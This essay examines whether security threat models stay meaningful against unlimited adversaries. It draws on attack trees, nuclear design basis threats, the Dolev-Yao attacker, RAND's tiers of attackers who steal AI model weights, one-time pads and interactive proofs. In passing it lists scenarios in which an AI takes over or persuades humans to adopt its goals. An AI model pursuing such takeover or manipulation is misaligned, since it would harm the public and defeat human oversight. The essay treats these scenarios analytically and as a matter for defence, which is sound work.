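# Can a Threat Model Be Meaningful When the Threat Is Unlimited Intelligence or Unlimited Power?

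## Threat models and four meanings of "unlimited"

A threat model describes what someone wants to protect, from whom, and what that opponent wants, can do and can reach. Computer security engineers write threat models to compare defences before paying for them. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have borrowed the practice, and some of them set no upper limit on the opponent's abilities, imagining a machine that outthinks every human and may go on improving. Critics object that such a threat model is empty, because no defence is better than any other against an opponent that can do anything. Whether they are right depends largely on what "unlimited" means, and people on both sides use the word in at least four senses.

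### The parts of a threat model

An accountant keeps a client's tax file in a steel cabinet in a locked office. The file is the *asset*. The client's former business partner is the *adversary*, the agent whose actions a defence must withstand (an adversary can also be a state or a machine). His *goal* is to read the file before a court hearing on Friday. His *capability* is modest. He can pick a cheap lock and has $5,000 to spend, but he will not use violence. His *access* is what he can reach. He can enter the building by day as a visitor, and he has no key but knows the cleaner, who has keys to both the office and the cabinet. A *defence* is anything the accountant can do to stop him, such as fitting a better lock or lodging the file with a bank until after the hearing.

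These parts vary independently. *Your Security Plan*, a guide from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, points out that a mobile phone company has the capability to look at all of a customer's records but is unlikely to publish them out of spite. Skill doesn't depend on access either. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Introduction to Secure Systems* compares adversaries who have physical access to a computer with a "16-year old wizard" at a keyboard in a faraway country, who may be far more skilled despite having much less access. *Toward a Secure System Engineering Methodology* (Salter, Saydjari and colleagues, 1998) describes adversaries by their resources, access and tolerance for risk. It advises designers to consider countermeasures only for attacks that fit the adversary's resources and objectives.

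With the parts filled in, the accountant can work out what to buy. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) describes a simple method, using a safe as an example. The analyst writes the adversary's goal at the top of a diagram and, underneath, either alternative ways of reaching it or the steps it requires. The goal costs the attacker as much as the cheapest alternative, or the total of all the steps if every one is required.

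Suppose, with invented figures, that the former partner can pick the office door for $200 and force the cabinet for another $300, or bribe the cleaner for $2,000. His cheapest route costs $500. If the office installs a door lock that costs $6,000 to defeat, he can still afford to bribe the cleaner. Paying the cleaner so well that a bribe would cost $8,000 does not help by itself, because the $500 route stays open. The two measures together raise his lowest cost to $6,300, which is more than he has. The same applies to Schneier's safe. If the owner raises the cost of bribing the person who knows the combination from $20,000 to $80,000, the cheapest attack rises only to $60,000, because the attacker switches to threats.

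The calculation needs an attacker with limits. *SSL and TLS*, Rescorla's 2001 book on internet security protocols, says that a threat model must also name the attacks that designers will not worry about. Designers who skip this step try to counter everything and end in "complete deadlock", he writes. His example is an unbreakable safe whose owner takes the papers out and reads them in front of a hidden camera.

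### A second use of the term

Writers on AI also use "threat model" to mean a story of how harm comes about. The essay *AI Neorealism*, for example, has a "Threat Model" section that lists routes to a catastrophe from which life on Earth could never recover: people use an AI to take over the world, an AI takes over on its own behalf, AI systems acquire nearly all the means of production through individually innocent trades, an AI persuades humans to adopt its goals, or AI-enabled weapons push rival militaries into pre-emptive strikes.

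Each of these resembles a branch of Schneier's diagram more than a description of an attacker, and the economic route may have no attacker. *A Brief Introduction to Information Security* (Böhme and Moore, 2013) separates security, which is protection against intentional malice, from safety, which is protection against accidents. Some AI stories concern security, some concern safety, and several involve both. The dispute about unlimited adversaries concerns threat models in the security engineer's sense. A story of catastrophe can be vivid and even correct without specifying the adversary's capability and access, but it is then hard to use for choosing a defence.

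### Why some AI writers set no ceiling

Three terms recur in this debate. A *superintelligence* is a finite system that is far better than the best humans at practically every cognitive task. *Alignment* means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its designers or users intend. An accountant who tells a machine to make sure no outsider ever reads the tax file has an alignment problem if the machine burns the file. *Friendly AI* is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for an AI whose goals are beneficial by design and stay so as it grows more capable. Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated the prospect of rapid AI self-improvement with the economist Robin Hanson in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). The programmer Wei Dai, replying to Nick Szabo in *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?*, called Friendly AI an "offensive approach"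 to security.

Yudkowsky argues that general AI is worrying because it is not automatically nice, by default does things that humans regard as harmful, and will have avenues to great intelligence and power. An economist answering him on Econlib (2016) found this flimsy, since no creature or species is automatically nice, humanity included, and wished that Yudkowsky had given a probability and a time frame for his scenarios. Someone who shares these doubts about likelihood can still think that, if such a machine did arrive, the threat could be analysed in the ordinary way. Critics of unlimited adversaries argue instead that the analysis would be worthless even if the machine were certain to come.

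The main reason to leave a threat's capability unlimited is that nobody knows where to set the limit. A safety argument that works only for systems below a certain level of ability fails when a system passes that level, possibly without anyone noticing. Security engineers face a milder version of this problem. As Böhme and Moore explain, an intelligent attacker anticipates simple probabilistic rules and adapts to them, so average failure rates are a poor guide. Engineers therefore imagine an adversary with extraordinary capability and check whether she could defeat the proposed defence. If she could not, they don't need to forecast how capable real attackers will be.

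*AI Neorealism* applies the habit to machines. It makes a "quasi-worst-case assumption" instead of relying on facts about how today's successful network architectures tend to learn, on the grounds that those tendencies may change drastically as systems grow. This is attractive because a conclusion that holds at every level of ability will hold at whatever level systems actually reach.

This habit has a drawback, though. In the traditional method that Böhme and Moore describe, the only verdicts are "secure" and "absolutely insecure", so engineers who assume an adversary strong enough to beat every defence will judge every defence absolutely insecure.

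### The ranking argument

The sceptic argues that a threat model exists to rank defences. If the adversary can achieve any outcome whatever the defender does, every defence scores the same and the model cannot rank them.

Let *H*(*d*) be the expected harm when the defender adopts defence *d*. One defence is better than another if its *H* is lower, so if *H*(*d*) is the same for every *d*, no defence is better than any other. Rescorla advises designers to spend on security only as long as the cost does not exceed the expected risk. Spending on a measure that doesn't reduce the risk is a waste of money, which leads to the even odder conclusion that the best policy against an unlimited adversary is to do nothing.

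In other words, the threat is not *addressable*, meaning that no available measure changes the probability or size of the harm. Practitioners would regard this as a serious defect in a threat model. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, written by security specialists, includes "What are we going to do about it?" among its four questions and lists "Admiration for the Problem" as a bad habit.

The best-known version of the argument is *This World of Ours* (Mickens, 2014), a satirical column by a Microsoft researcher. It reduces all threat models to two, in which the adversary either is or is not the Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. Against everyone else, a good password and some caution with email will probably do. Against the Mossad, Mickens's table of solutions suggests magical amulets and faking one's own death, but the reader is doomed regardless. The satire works because the elaborate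 attackers in security papers often do have, as he puts it, fantastic yet oddly constrained powers. But the Mossad has a limited budget, limited staff and other priorities. Mickens makes the case hopeless by treating a much stronger adversary as one that is certain to win, and people who make the argument seriously often do the same.

### Four adversaries at the office door

The slide causes no error if the adversary is omnipotent. *Unlimited power* is the assumption that an adversary can bring about any outcome it chooses. If the former partner had this power, he could open the new lock and the bank vault, and he could restore the file even if the accountant shredded it. *H* is constant by definition. The ranking argument is valid here, and it rules out every measure except those that affect what the adversary chooses or whether it exists.

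*Unlimited intelligence* is the weaker assumption that the adversary can reason or compute without bound. It does not specify what the adversary can access. Suppose the former partner can compute anything instantly but is still standing in the corridor without a key. If the accountant has left an ordinary password-protected copy of the file where he can take it, a longer password does not help, because he can try every possible password. It would help a great deal to keep the copy out of his reach. He may also work out exactly what to say to the cleaner, so the accountant has to count talking to her as a form of access. The defences score differently than they did against the ordinary adversary, but some still score better than others.

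Schneier's diagrams show why. An analyst can mark each step "possible" or "impossible" instead of assigning it a cost, and a route that needs several steps is impossible if any one of them is. Unlimited computation makes many impossible steps possible, but it does not by itself put the attacker inside a room or give him a message he never received. Engineers already work with adversaries of roughly this kind. The IETF, which writes technical standards for the internet, has a threat model for OAuth, a protocol that lets people allow one online service to use their account at another. In that model, the attacker has "unlimited resources to mount an attack" but cannot listen to the traffic between two of the servers involved. *AI Neorealism* sets a similar limit, since even in its worst case people can hide facts about the world from an "arbitrarily powerful model".

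Theorists sometimes mean something more abstract, the mathematical limit of ever better optimisation. Let *A*(*d*) be the set of everything the adversary can do once defence *d* is in place, and let *u*(*a*) measure how well an action *a* serves its goal. A better searcher finds better actions, up to the maximum of *u*(*a*) over *A*(*d*). In the office, this is a former partner who always takes the best available route, however obscure. The earlier calculation already assumed this when it used the cost of the cheapest route to the file. So the accountant's ranking doesn't change. The better lock and the higher wage still work together, and the higher wage alone is still useless. The maximum is also a useful bound, since no weaker searcher with the same options and goal can exceed it.

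The hard part is writing down *A*(*d*), because a real adversary searches the building and the accountant has only a diagram of it. Schneier admits there is always a chance that the analyst forgot an attack, and a perfect searcher will find that attack if it is the best one. A ranking based on an incomplete list can be badly wrong. This is a good reason to distrust particular threat models of very strong adversaries, but the problem arises because the defender doesn't know all the options, which would also be true with a merely clever burglar.

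The remaining meaning is ability that is finite and physical but above any level we can name. Superintelligence, as defined above, belongs here, and so does most of the current disagreement. It is reasonable to claim that for any lock the accountant can name, there might be a burglar good enough to open it. This is easy to confuse with the claim that one burglar can open every lock, which does not follow from it.

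Suppose the burglar's skill *s* is unknown, and a lock of difficulty *L* fails whenever *s* is greater than *L*. The chance of a break-in is then P(*s* > *L*). A harder lock never raises this chance, and lowers it if there is some probability that *s* lies between the old lock's difficulty and the new one's. This is true even if nobody can rule out any value of *s*, however high. A lock can also help by delaying the burglar. The former partner needs the file by Friday, so a lock that holds a brilliant burglar until Saturday is good enough.

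Practitioners seem comfortable accepting that no defence stops every possible attacker while still assessing defences against particular ones. The security guidance of HelseID, a login service for the Norwegian health sector, concedes that "given a strong enough attacker any protocol is insecure" and then assesses defences against strong and very strong attackers. For AI specifically, Nintil's blog essay *Set Sail For Fail?* excludes powers such as convincing anyone of anything, because they may run into physical limits. It considers what an AI could do with advantages such as reaction speed and memory.

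The sceptic can still reply that the inequality may hold but be too small to matter. If a superintelligence is so far ahead that the best and worst locks differ only in the tenth decimal place, the accountant can rank them but has no reason to act on the ranking. By this point, however, the argument is no longer about logic but about how far superior ability can make up for missing access, time and materials, and whether the defender can find measures whose effect does not shrink as the adversary gets better.

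## How security practice sets limits on the attacker

Regulators require the guards at a nuclear power station to stop a particular attacker that the state has described in writing, not an invading army, which the guards could not hold off. Designers of network protocols and specialists who study the theft of AI models also begin by writing down what the attacker cannot do. The three groups limit different things, and what each can then show depends on which limit it chose.

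### The attacker a nuclear site must stop

A *design basis threat* is the strongest attacker that a state requires a protected site to withstand. The International Atomic Energy Agency explains how to write one in its non-binding guidance, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021).

Government agencies begin by collecting what they know about possible attackers, from intelligence reports to past attacks on other kinds of infrastructure. The guidance lists twenty attributes to consider, including funding, explosives, knowledge of the site and willingness to die. The agencies can then exclude an attacker who lacks the means to cause unacceptable radiological consequences, or who has neither the motive nor the intention. They should not exclude one because the existing fences and guards would stop him. If they did, the operator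 could later remove the guards on the grounds that the design basis threat did not require them. The agencies should record the reason for each exclusion and reconsider the exclusion when they receive relevant new information.

They then group the remaining attackers into types, such as terrorists or criminals. The IAEA asks for each type to have a combination of traits that could realistically occur together. It advises against giving the terrorist type the numbers of the largest group, the money of the richest and the willingness to die of the most fanatical. Combining extremes in this way can easily produce an all-powerful opponent without evidence that one exists.

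Officials may raise the attacker capabilities assumed in a design basis threat to allow for gaps in intelligence, or lower them if the protection would cost society too much for what it achieves. The limit on the attacker therefore reflects both a forecast and a decision about spending.

The American version is public, at least in outline. The *Purpose and scope* section of the federal rules on nuclear protection (10 CFR 73.1) describes attackers who have military training, are willing to kill or be killed, and know which equipment to attack. They carry automatic weapons with silencers, incapacitating agents and explosives. They may have an insider who passes them information, disables alarms or joins the fighting. They can come by land or water, in one group or several. The rule also lists vehicle bombs on land and water and a cyber attack, although it exempts some licensees from the vehicle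 bomb provisions.

The IAEA's published guidance gives no number of attackers. Its model table has a row for the state to fill in, and the guidance advises states to protect a working design basis threat as sensitive information. An attacker who learned that a site had prepared for six people could bring more.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactor operators, says they must defend against the attackers in the rule "with high assurance". The commission has had design basis threats in its regulations since 1979 and amended them in *Design Basis Threat* (2007). Regular revision matters because a limit based on past attackers may be too low. The IAEA gives 12 to 18 months as an example of a review period, and wants states to be able to act sooner if an attacker proves to have an unexpected ability.

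Nuclear regulators, like the writers on AI who set no ceiling on the attacker, do not know how capable future attackers will be. They add a safety margin and set a date for the next review. Under the IAEA guidance, poor data are a reason to consider writing a design basis threat even for a site where an attack would do less damage. A state may also design a new site against a stronger attacker than current evidence supports, because upgrades cost more once the site is running.

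Attackers above the limit become mainly the state's responsibility, though the operator may still have to help. For example, the revised American rule covered attacks by land, water and the internet but not by air, as World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reported, so operators do not have to be able to shoot down an airliner. But in March 2009 the commission required reactors to have fire mitigation strategies and procedures for responding to specific aircraft threats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014).

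### Total control of the network, no power over the cipher

Protocol designers often assume an attacker who has complete control of the network but cannot break the ciphers. This is the Dolev-Yao attacker, named after the computer scientists Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao, who described him in their 1983 paper *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*. He can read, block, alter or replay any message, and he can send his own under anyone's name. But without the right key, he cannot read or change the contents of an encrypted message.

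Suppose the accountant's client wants to email the accountant a secret *M*. The client encrypts *M* so that only the accountant can open it, written *E*(accountant, *M*), and sends the result with the client's name on the outside. To confirm receipt, the accountant encrypts *M* for whoever is named on the outside and sends it back.

The former business partner intercepts the client's message, replaces the client's name with his own and passes it on. The accountant opens it and replies with *E*(partner, *M*), which the partner can read. The partner learns the secret without attacking the cipher, so a stronger cipher would not have stopped him.

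The repair puts the sender's name inside the encryption. The client sends *E*(accountant, client + *M*), and the accountant replies only to the person named inside, with *E*(client, accountant + *M*). To check the repair, a designer starts with everything the attacker knows and adds whatever the attacker can derive from it. The attacker can split and join messages, encrypt anything he knows for anyone, and open messages encrypted for him. He can also send any result to the client or the accountant and add the reply to what he knows.

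*M* never enters the collection in readable form. It travels only in messages that only the client or the accountant can open, and neither will re-encrypt it for a third person. This remains true no matter how many messages the partner sends or how cleverly he orders them.

Some defences therefore keep their value as the adversary gets better at scheming, because the proof already covers every scheme the rules allow. The proof depends on assumptions about both what the adversary can do and what he cannot do. If the partner could break any cipher, the original and repaired protocols would both fail and nobody could rank them, while neither would need repair if he had no access to the network.

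But the proof depends on its assumption about the cipher. Some real ciphers let an attacker alter an encrypted message in a predictable way without reading it. If the client used one of these, the partner might be able to change the client's name to his own, and the proof, though still valid, would not apply to the client's cipher. Whether any cipher deserves such trust against unlimited computing power is a question for cryptography. The model also leaves out the possibility that the partner reads *M* over the accountant's shoulder.

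An attacker who controls the whole network can block every message, so no design can guarantee that *M* arrives. Designers using this model instead prove that a message stays secret or that it came from the right person. Whether the attacker can be defeated therefore depends on whether the defender needs the message to arrive or only needs it kept secret.

### Five categories of thief

The *weights* of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. Someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American policy research organisation RAND, sorts possible thieves into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines a security level to match each one. Each category describes the rough upper limit of an operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026)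 reprints the categories unchanged.

| Category | People and time | Budget | Starting advantages | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | None | SL1 can likely thwart them |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | SL2 can likely thwart most of them |
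| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure; insiders have less money and skill but sensitive access | SL3 can likely thwart them |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies and similar groups | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | SL4 can likely thwart most of them |
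| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them |

To decide which measures belong at which level, RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, ranging from guessing passwords to a military takeover. Experts rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack would be for each category of attacker against an average technology company with basic security. RAND assigned each measure to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack it counters. Eight attacks were probably out of reach for the three weaker categories but feasible for one or both of the stronger ones. A developer worried only about criminals can therefore spend its money on defenses against the other attacks.

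The number of independent security layers required rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL5, weights not in production use sit on a network with no outside connection, and even people with approved access should be unable to carry large amounts of data out of the room. RAND said in 2024 that achieving SL5 "is currently not possible" and would likely require help from the national security community. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, later proposed a national programme to reach it.

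The experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A developer should probably treat the upper levels as informed guesses. The evidence is also skewed, because many of the most advanced operations never become public.

Even the highest category, however, is limited to about a thousand people and a billion dollars. RAND also mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state trying to steal the weights in secret. A company would find it significantly harder to protect the weights from its own government if that government were prepared to use its powers at home.

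The 2026 work applies the same five attackers to a different asset, the techniques and design knowledge behind AI models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 ways to steal these. Several are feasible even for amateurs, because they rely on mistakes such as exposed passwords, badly configured systems or careless handling of former employees. Someone may pass on a valuable idea in a conversation at a conference, whereas a file of several terabytes is hard to carry out unnoticed. The main remedy they propose is to divide up the knowledge so that few people have all of it. This reduces what an attacker can reach, however clever he is.

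### Does raising the attacker's cost help?

The most pessimistic of these experts seriously hold the view that Mickens presents as a joke in *This World of Ours*. In the paper, an encrypted web connection does not deter the Mossad, because it can replace the target's phone with a piece of uranium shaped like a phone. The example shows that one good defence leaves the other routes open, as the accountant found with the cleaner's wages. RAND likewise warns that investing more against malicious code does not compensate for a gap in physical security or a vulnerability to bribery.

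The usual reply is that even the Mossad has to choose its targets. According to RAND, the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of operations are OC5. At the full budgets in the table, a billion dollars pays for 100 OC4 operations or one OC5 operation. A developer that only an OC5 operation can rob is still not safe, but the attacker must give up a great deal to rob it, more than most targets are worth.

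This is a good reply for most organisations, but it is weaker for the developer of the world's most capable model, who may well be among the handful of targets. A defence that raises the cost of theft to $1 billion will not deter a state that values the weights at $5 billion.

Measuring a defence by how much it adds to the price of an attack also fails if the attacker has already paid. An analyst might estimate that a way to take over a web browser costs $500,000 to find or buy, and conclude that a defence that forces attackers to use one adds $500,000 to the price of an attack. But RAND notes that states maintain such tools and use them repeatedly. If a state uses this one against 50 targets, it costs $10,000 per target. Each use adds some further cost because it risks revealing the flaw to people who will fix it, but the defence still adds much less than $500,000 to the price of each attack.

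The problem is worse when the attacker can easily repeat an attempt. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds and *n* the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 5% and 20 attempts, this is about 64%. A measure that halves *p* lowers it to about 40%, which is worth having. With 200 attempts, the chance is above 99% with or without the measure, so the measure makes little difference unless the defender can also detect failed attempts and stop the attacker.

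AI could make these conditions more common. The categories in the table are based on skilled people and the money to pay them, and Nevo expects AI models to empower attackers with fewer resources. If software can do the work of a hundred specialists, headcount would no longer be a limit, and someone with an OC2 budget might be able to mount something close to an OC4 operation. Making attacks more demanding would still help where the attacker is short of something other than labour, such as a way into the building or a second chance after being caught. The argument applies to a very capable machine only to the extent that the machine is also short of something it needs.

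### Who deals with the attackers left out

A standard can leave out an attacker because he is unlikely to do much harm, or because stopping him is somebody else's job. In the first case, a sensible defender can spend the money on something else. In the second, the attacker is no less dangerous for being left out, and the site is protected only if whoever is responsible for stopping him does the work.

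Nuclear practice uses both reasons at different stages. Officials judge risk when they screen out a group that has neither motive nor intention. They mostly divide responsibility when they set the level above which the state takes over, and the IAEA expects the state to have a contingency plan for attackers above that level. Cost affects where the level falls, so the division does not depend only on who is better equipped. Protocol designers who leave out code-breaking are also dividing responsibility. They rely on cipher designers to prevent it, without judging how likely it is.

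Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave the other kind of reason in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy's ASL-3 security standard covered criminal groups, terrorists and employees, but not state programmes that specifically targeted the company. Anthropic reasoned that testing should confirm that a model at this level would not meaningfully increase such states' ability to do harm. This is a reasonable judgement about risk, but it depends on the model. It would no longer hold once a model could add substantially to what a state can do, which is why standards of this kind tie security to *capability thresholds*, stated levels of AI ability at which a developer must add safeguards.

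Brass-Gershovich and colleagues present their security levels as a description of what an organisation would probably need to protect a certain insight from a certain attacker. The developer still has to decide which attackers to defend against, and a company that stops at level 3 has to explain why it left out state attackers. If its only reason is that level 4 costs too much, the danger remains, and much of it falls on people outside the company whom a stolen model could harm.

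Handing over responsibility for a threat works only if someone with the means to handle it has accepted it. A nuclear operator can hand it to the police and the army. RAND says AI developers will likely need help from the national security community against a top-priority theft of model weights, but that does not make anyone responsible for providing it. An adversary stronger than every state would be harder still to hand over, because no more powerful body exists to take responsibility. Leaving such an adversary out of the threat model would be reasonable only with good grounds to think that it will not appear or that no available measure would make any difference.

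## Unlimited computing power in cryptography

Designers who use the Dolev-Yao attacker assume that he cannot break the cipher, and they leave it to cryptographers to make that true. A cipher has *information-theoretic security* if it holds even against an adversary with unlimited computing power, and *computational security* if it holds only while the adversary cannot perform some infeasibly large computation. Cryptographers have been proving theorems about information-theoretic security since 1949, including which defences work and exactly when they stop working. If the ranking argument applied to unlimited reasoning, nobody could have proved anything useful about this kind of security.

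### A message that no computation can recover

Suppose the client must tell the accountant whether to settle the dispute with the former partner (1) or fight it in court (0). The partner will intercept the message, can compute anything instantly and knows their encryption method. Cryptographers normally assume that the adversary knows the method. Reyzin's *Notes for BU CAS CS 538* traces this assumption to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who suggested in 1883 that the key is the only part of a cipher that one can hope to keep secret.

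At their last meeting, the client and the accountant flipped a fair coin and both wrote down the result as a key, 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The client now sends 0 if the message and the key are the same, and 1 if they differ. Mathematicians call this operation exclusive-or and write it *C* = *M* ⊕ *K*, where *M* is the message, *K* is the key and *C* is the ciphertext the client sends. The accountant recovers the message by applying the key again, because *C* ⊕ *K* = *M*.

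From what he knows of the client, the partner already thinks there is a 70% chance of a settlement. Four things can happen.

| Message | Key | Ciphertext | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (settle) | 0 | 1 | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 |
| 0 (fight) | 1 | 1 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 |
| 1 (settle) | 1 | 0 | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 |
| 0 (fight) | 0 | 0 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 |

If he intercepts a 1, only the first two rows are possible, and their probabilities add up to 0.5. The client is settling in one of those rows, which has probability 0.35. The chance of a settlement is therefore 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.7, which is what he thought before. Intercepting a 0 also leaves his estimate at 0.7. Any other starting estimate *p* would stay the same too, because *p*/2 divided by *p*/2 + (1 − *p*)/2 is *p*.

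The mathematician Claude Shannon named this property *perfect secrecy* in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). A cipher has it if

P(*M* = *m* | *C* = *c*) = P(*M* = *m*)

for every message *m* and every ciphertext *c* that can occur. The left side is the probability of a message after seeing the ciphertext, and the right side is its probability before. The equation does not mention computing power, and it doesn't need to. The partner can reason perfectly from the ciphertext and will end up with the opinion he started with.

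For a longer message, the client repeats the procedure with a new coin flip for every bit. This is the *one-time pad*, which Gilbert Vernam patented in 1919. A message of *n* bits has 2^*n* equally likely keys, and for any message and ciphertext of that length, exactly one key turns the message into the ciphertext. A partner who tries every key will therefore recover every possible message of that length, including both SETTLE and REFUSE, with nothing to show which one the client wrote. Trying every password worked on the tax file because only one password produced a readable file.

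### What the proof requires

The key must be random, secret, as long as the message and used only once. If the coin is bent and lands tails nine times out of ten, a partner who intercepts a 1 can raise his estimate of the chance of a settlement from 70% to about 95%. If he has a copy of the key, he can read the message.

The length condition comes from Shannon's proof that a perfectly secret cipher needs at least as many possible keys as possible messages. Suppose a cipher has four possible messages and three keys. The partner can decrypt the ciphertext with each key and get at most three messages, so he can rule out at least one of the four, and the secrecy is not perfect. The client and the accountant therefore need a key at least as long as all the messages they will ever send, and they must exchange it safely in advance, which is too much trouble for most purposes. Reyzin notes that cryptographers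 have to assume the adversary's computing power is limited to get anything more efficient.

The easiest mistake is to use a key twice. If the client encrypts two messages with the same key, the partner can combine the ciphertexts and the key cancels out, because *C*₁ ⊕ *C*₂ = *M*₁ ⊕ *M*₂. If the messages are one-bit answers, he learns whether they were the same, and if they are long letters, he can guess a likely phrase in one and see whether sensible words appear in the other.

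Soviet intelligence officers used pads with this flaw in the 1940s. They encoded their telegrams and then added numbers from a one-time pad. Cryptologic Almanac's *VENONA*, an official history from the US National Security Agency, describes how American cable companies collected the telegrams for the Army from 1939. The Army did not seriously try to read them until February 1943 because it believed the system was unbreakable. But the Soviet company that made the pads had produced about 35,000 duplicate pages under pressure from the German advance on Moscow. The duplicates went to widely separated users to try to limit the damage.

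In October 1943, Lieutenant Richard Hallock's team found signs of repeated key. A year later, Genevieve Feinstein worked out that the telegrams contained unencrypted groups of numbers from the pad, so two telegrams with the same group in the same position had used the same page. The analysts could then remove the key and attack the code underneath. Meredith Gardner read the first message in February 1946. The Americans eventually read at least part of about 3,000 messages out of many thousands and identified more than 200 people connected with Soviet intelligence, including several who had passed on atomic secrets. The Soviets learned of the project in 1949 through Kim Philby, their agent in Britain, according to OSTI's *The VENONA Intercepts*, a history from the US Department of Energy, but they could do nothing to stop it.

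The analysts had no supercomputers, captured pads or stolen codebook. They could read the Soviet messages because some pages of the one-time pads had been printed more than once. If every page had been unique, even an adversary with unlimited computing power could not have read them. The best defense against either opponent was to print each page only once.

The proof covers only secrecy. The one-time pad lets an attacker alter a message without reading it. If the partner changes the 1 to a 0 in transit, the accountant will decrypt "settle" as "fight" without noticing.

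### Questioning an unlimited prover

A one-time pad keeps information from an unlimited reasoner. Sometimes people instead want to get an answer from a much more powerful reasoner that may be lying. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) described a way to do this in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*. A *prover* with "infinite power" tries to convince a *verifier* that a statement is true. The verifier is an ordinary computer that can ask questions and flip coins, but it must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the statement's length.

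An *interactive proof* has to meet two conditions. If the statement is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier with very high probability. If it is false, no prover can convince the verifier except with very small probability, whatever strategy it uses. The verifier has to trust only that its own coin flips are random, and doesn't need to trust the prover or even know what it is.

The textbook chapter *Interactive proofs* explains the idea with a taste test. Marla claims she can tell Coke from Pepsi. Arthur fills two cups while her back is turned, choosing their order at random, and asks her which is which. She might guess correctly once, but if she is right 50 times in a row, he can believe her, even though he can't taste the difference himself.

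The standard mathematical example uses graphs. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and two graphs are *isomorphic* if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Someone who knows the relabelling can prove that two graphs are isomorphic by showing it. Proving that no relabelling works is harder. Two graphs with 20 points each have about 2.4 × 10^18 possible relabellings, and nobody knows a general method for writing a short proof that all of them fail.

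Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (1991), gave an interactive proof instead. The prover claims that two graphs, G₁ and G₂, are not isomorphic. One round goes as follows:

1. The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose G₁ or G₂.
2. It relabels the points of the chosen graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph the verifier chose.
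4. The verifier rejects the claim if the answer is wrong.

Suppose G₁ is four points joined in a row and G₂ is one point joined to three others. Only G₂ has a point with three lines, and shuffling the labels doesn't change that, so the prover can always tell which graph the verifier shuffled.

Now suppose the prover is lying and the two graphs are the same apart from their labels. Every shuffled graph is then as likely to have come from G₁ as from G₂. Let *q* be the fraction of shuffled graphs for which the prover would answer "G₁". It is right with probability *q* when the coin chose G₁ and with probability 1 − *q* when the coin chose G₂, so its overall chance of surviving the round is

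½*q* + ½(1 − *q*) = ½.

The *q* drops out, so the prover's strategy makes no difference. A lying prover passes 20 rounds with probability 1/2^20, or about one in a million, and the verifier can reduce this further by asking more questions. As with the one-time pad, superior intelligence doesn't help, because the shuffled graph contains no information about the coin flip.

Goldreich and colleagues distinguish proofs of this kind from "arguments", in which fooling the verifier is infeasible but not impossible. An argument is convincing only if the prover's computing power is limited, an assumption the graph protocol does not need.

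### Why the coins matter

The protocol fails if the prover can see the verifier's coin. The prover can then name the chosen graph every time, whether or not the graphs are different, so its correct answers prove nothing, no matter how many questions the verifier asks. Rubinfeld and de Castro (2017), in *Lecture 6*, call the coin's secrecy crucial. It is a limit on access, like the secrecy of a key.

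*Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser and Sipser, 1986) shows that a verifier does not always need secrets, because any proof with hidden coins can be turned into one where the prover sees every flip as it happens. In the graph problem, the prover shows that G₁ and G₂ are different by showing that together they have many relabelled versions. A graph with *n* points and no symmetries has *n*! versions (*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1), so two different graphs have 2*n*! between them and two isomorphic graphs have only *n*!. The verifier openly picks a random rule for sorting graphs into bins, picks a bin, and asks for a version that lands in it. When the graphs are different, the prover has twice as many versions to choose from and succeeds noticeably more often, so the verifier can tell the two cases apart over enough rounds.

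The prover still must not be able to choose the coin flips or, in longer conversations, predict them. If it could predict every question, it could write out the whole conversation in advance, and the verifier would learn no more than it could from a written proof.

A small example of another protocol shows how much foresight would help a prover. The statement "*x* or *y*" is true in three of its four possible cases. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, it becomes the formula P(*x*, *y*) = *x* + *y* − *xy*, whose sum over the four cases is 3. Suppose the prover falsely claims that the sum is 4.

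The verifier asks for a formula that gives the total for each value of *x*. The correct one is P(*x*, 0) + P(*x*, 1) = *x* + 1, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. The liar therefore has to send a different straight line whose values add up to 4, such as the constant 2. The verifier then picks a random number from 0 to 100, using arithmetic that wraps around at 101 like the hours on a clock. If it picks 7, the liar has to defend the value 2 when the correct value is 8. They do the same for *y*, and then the verifier works out P at the two random numbers and compares the result with the value the liar is defending.

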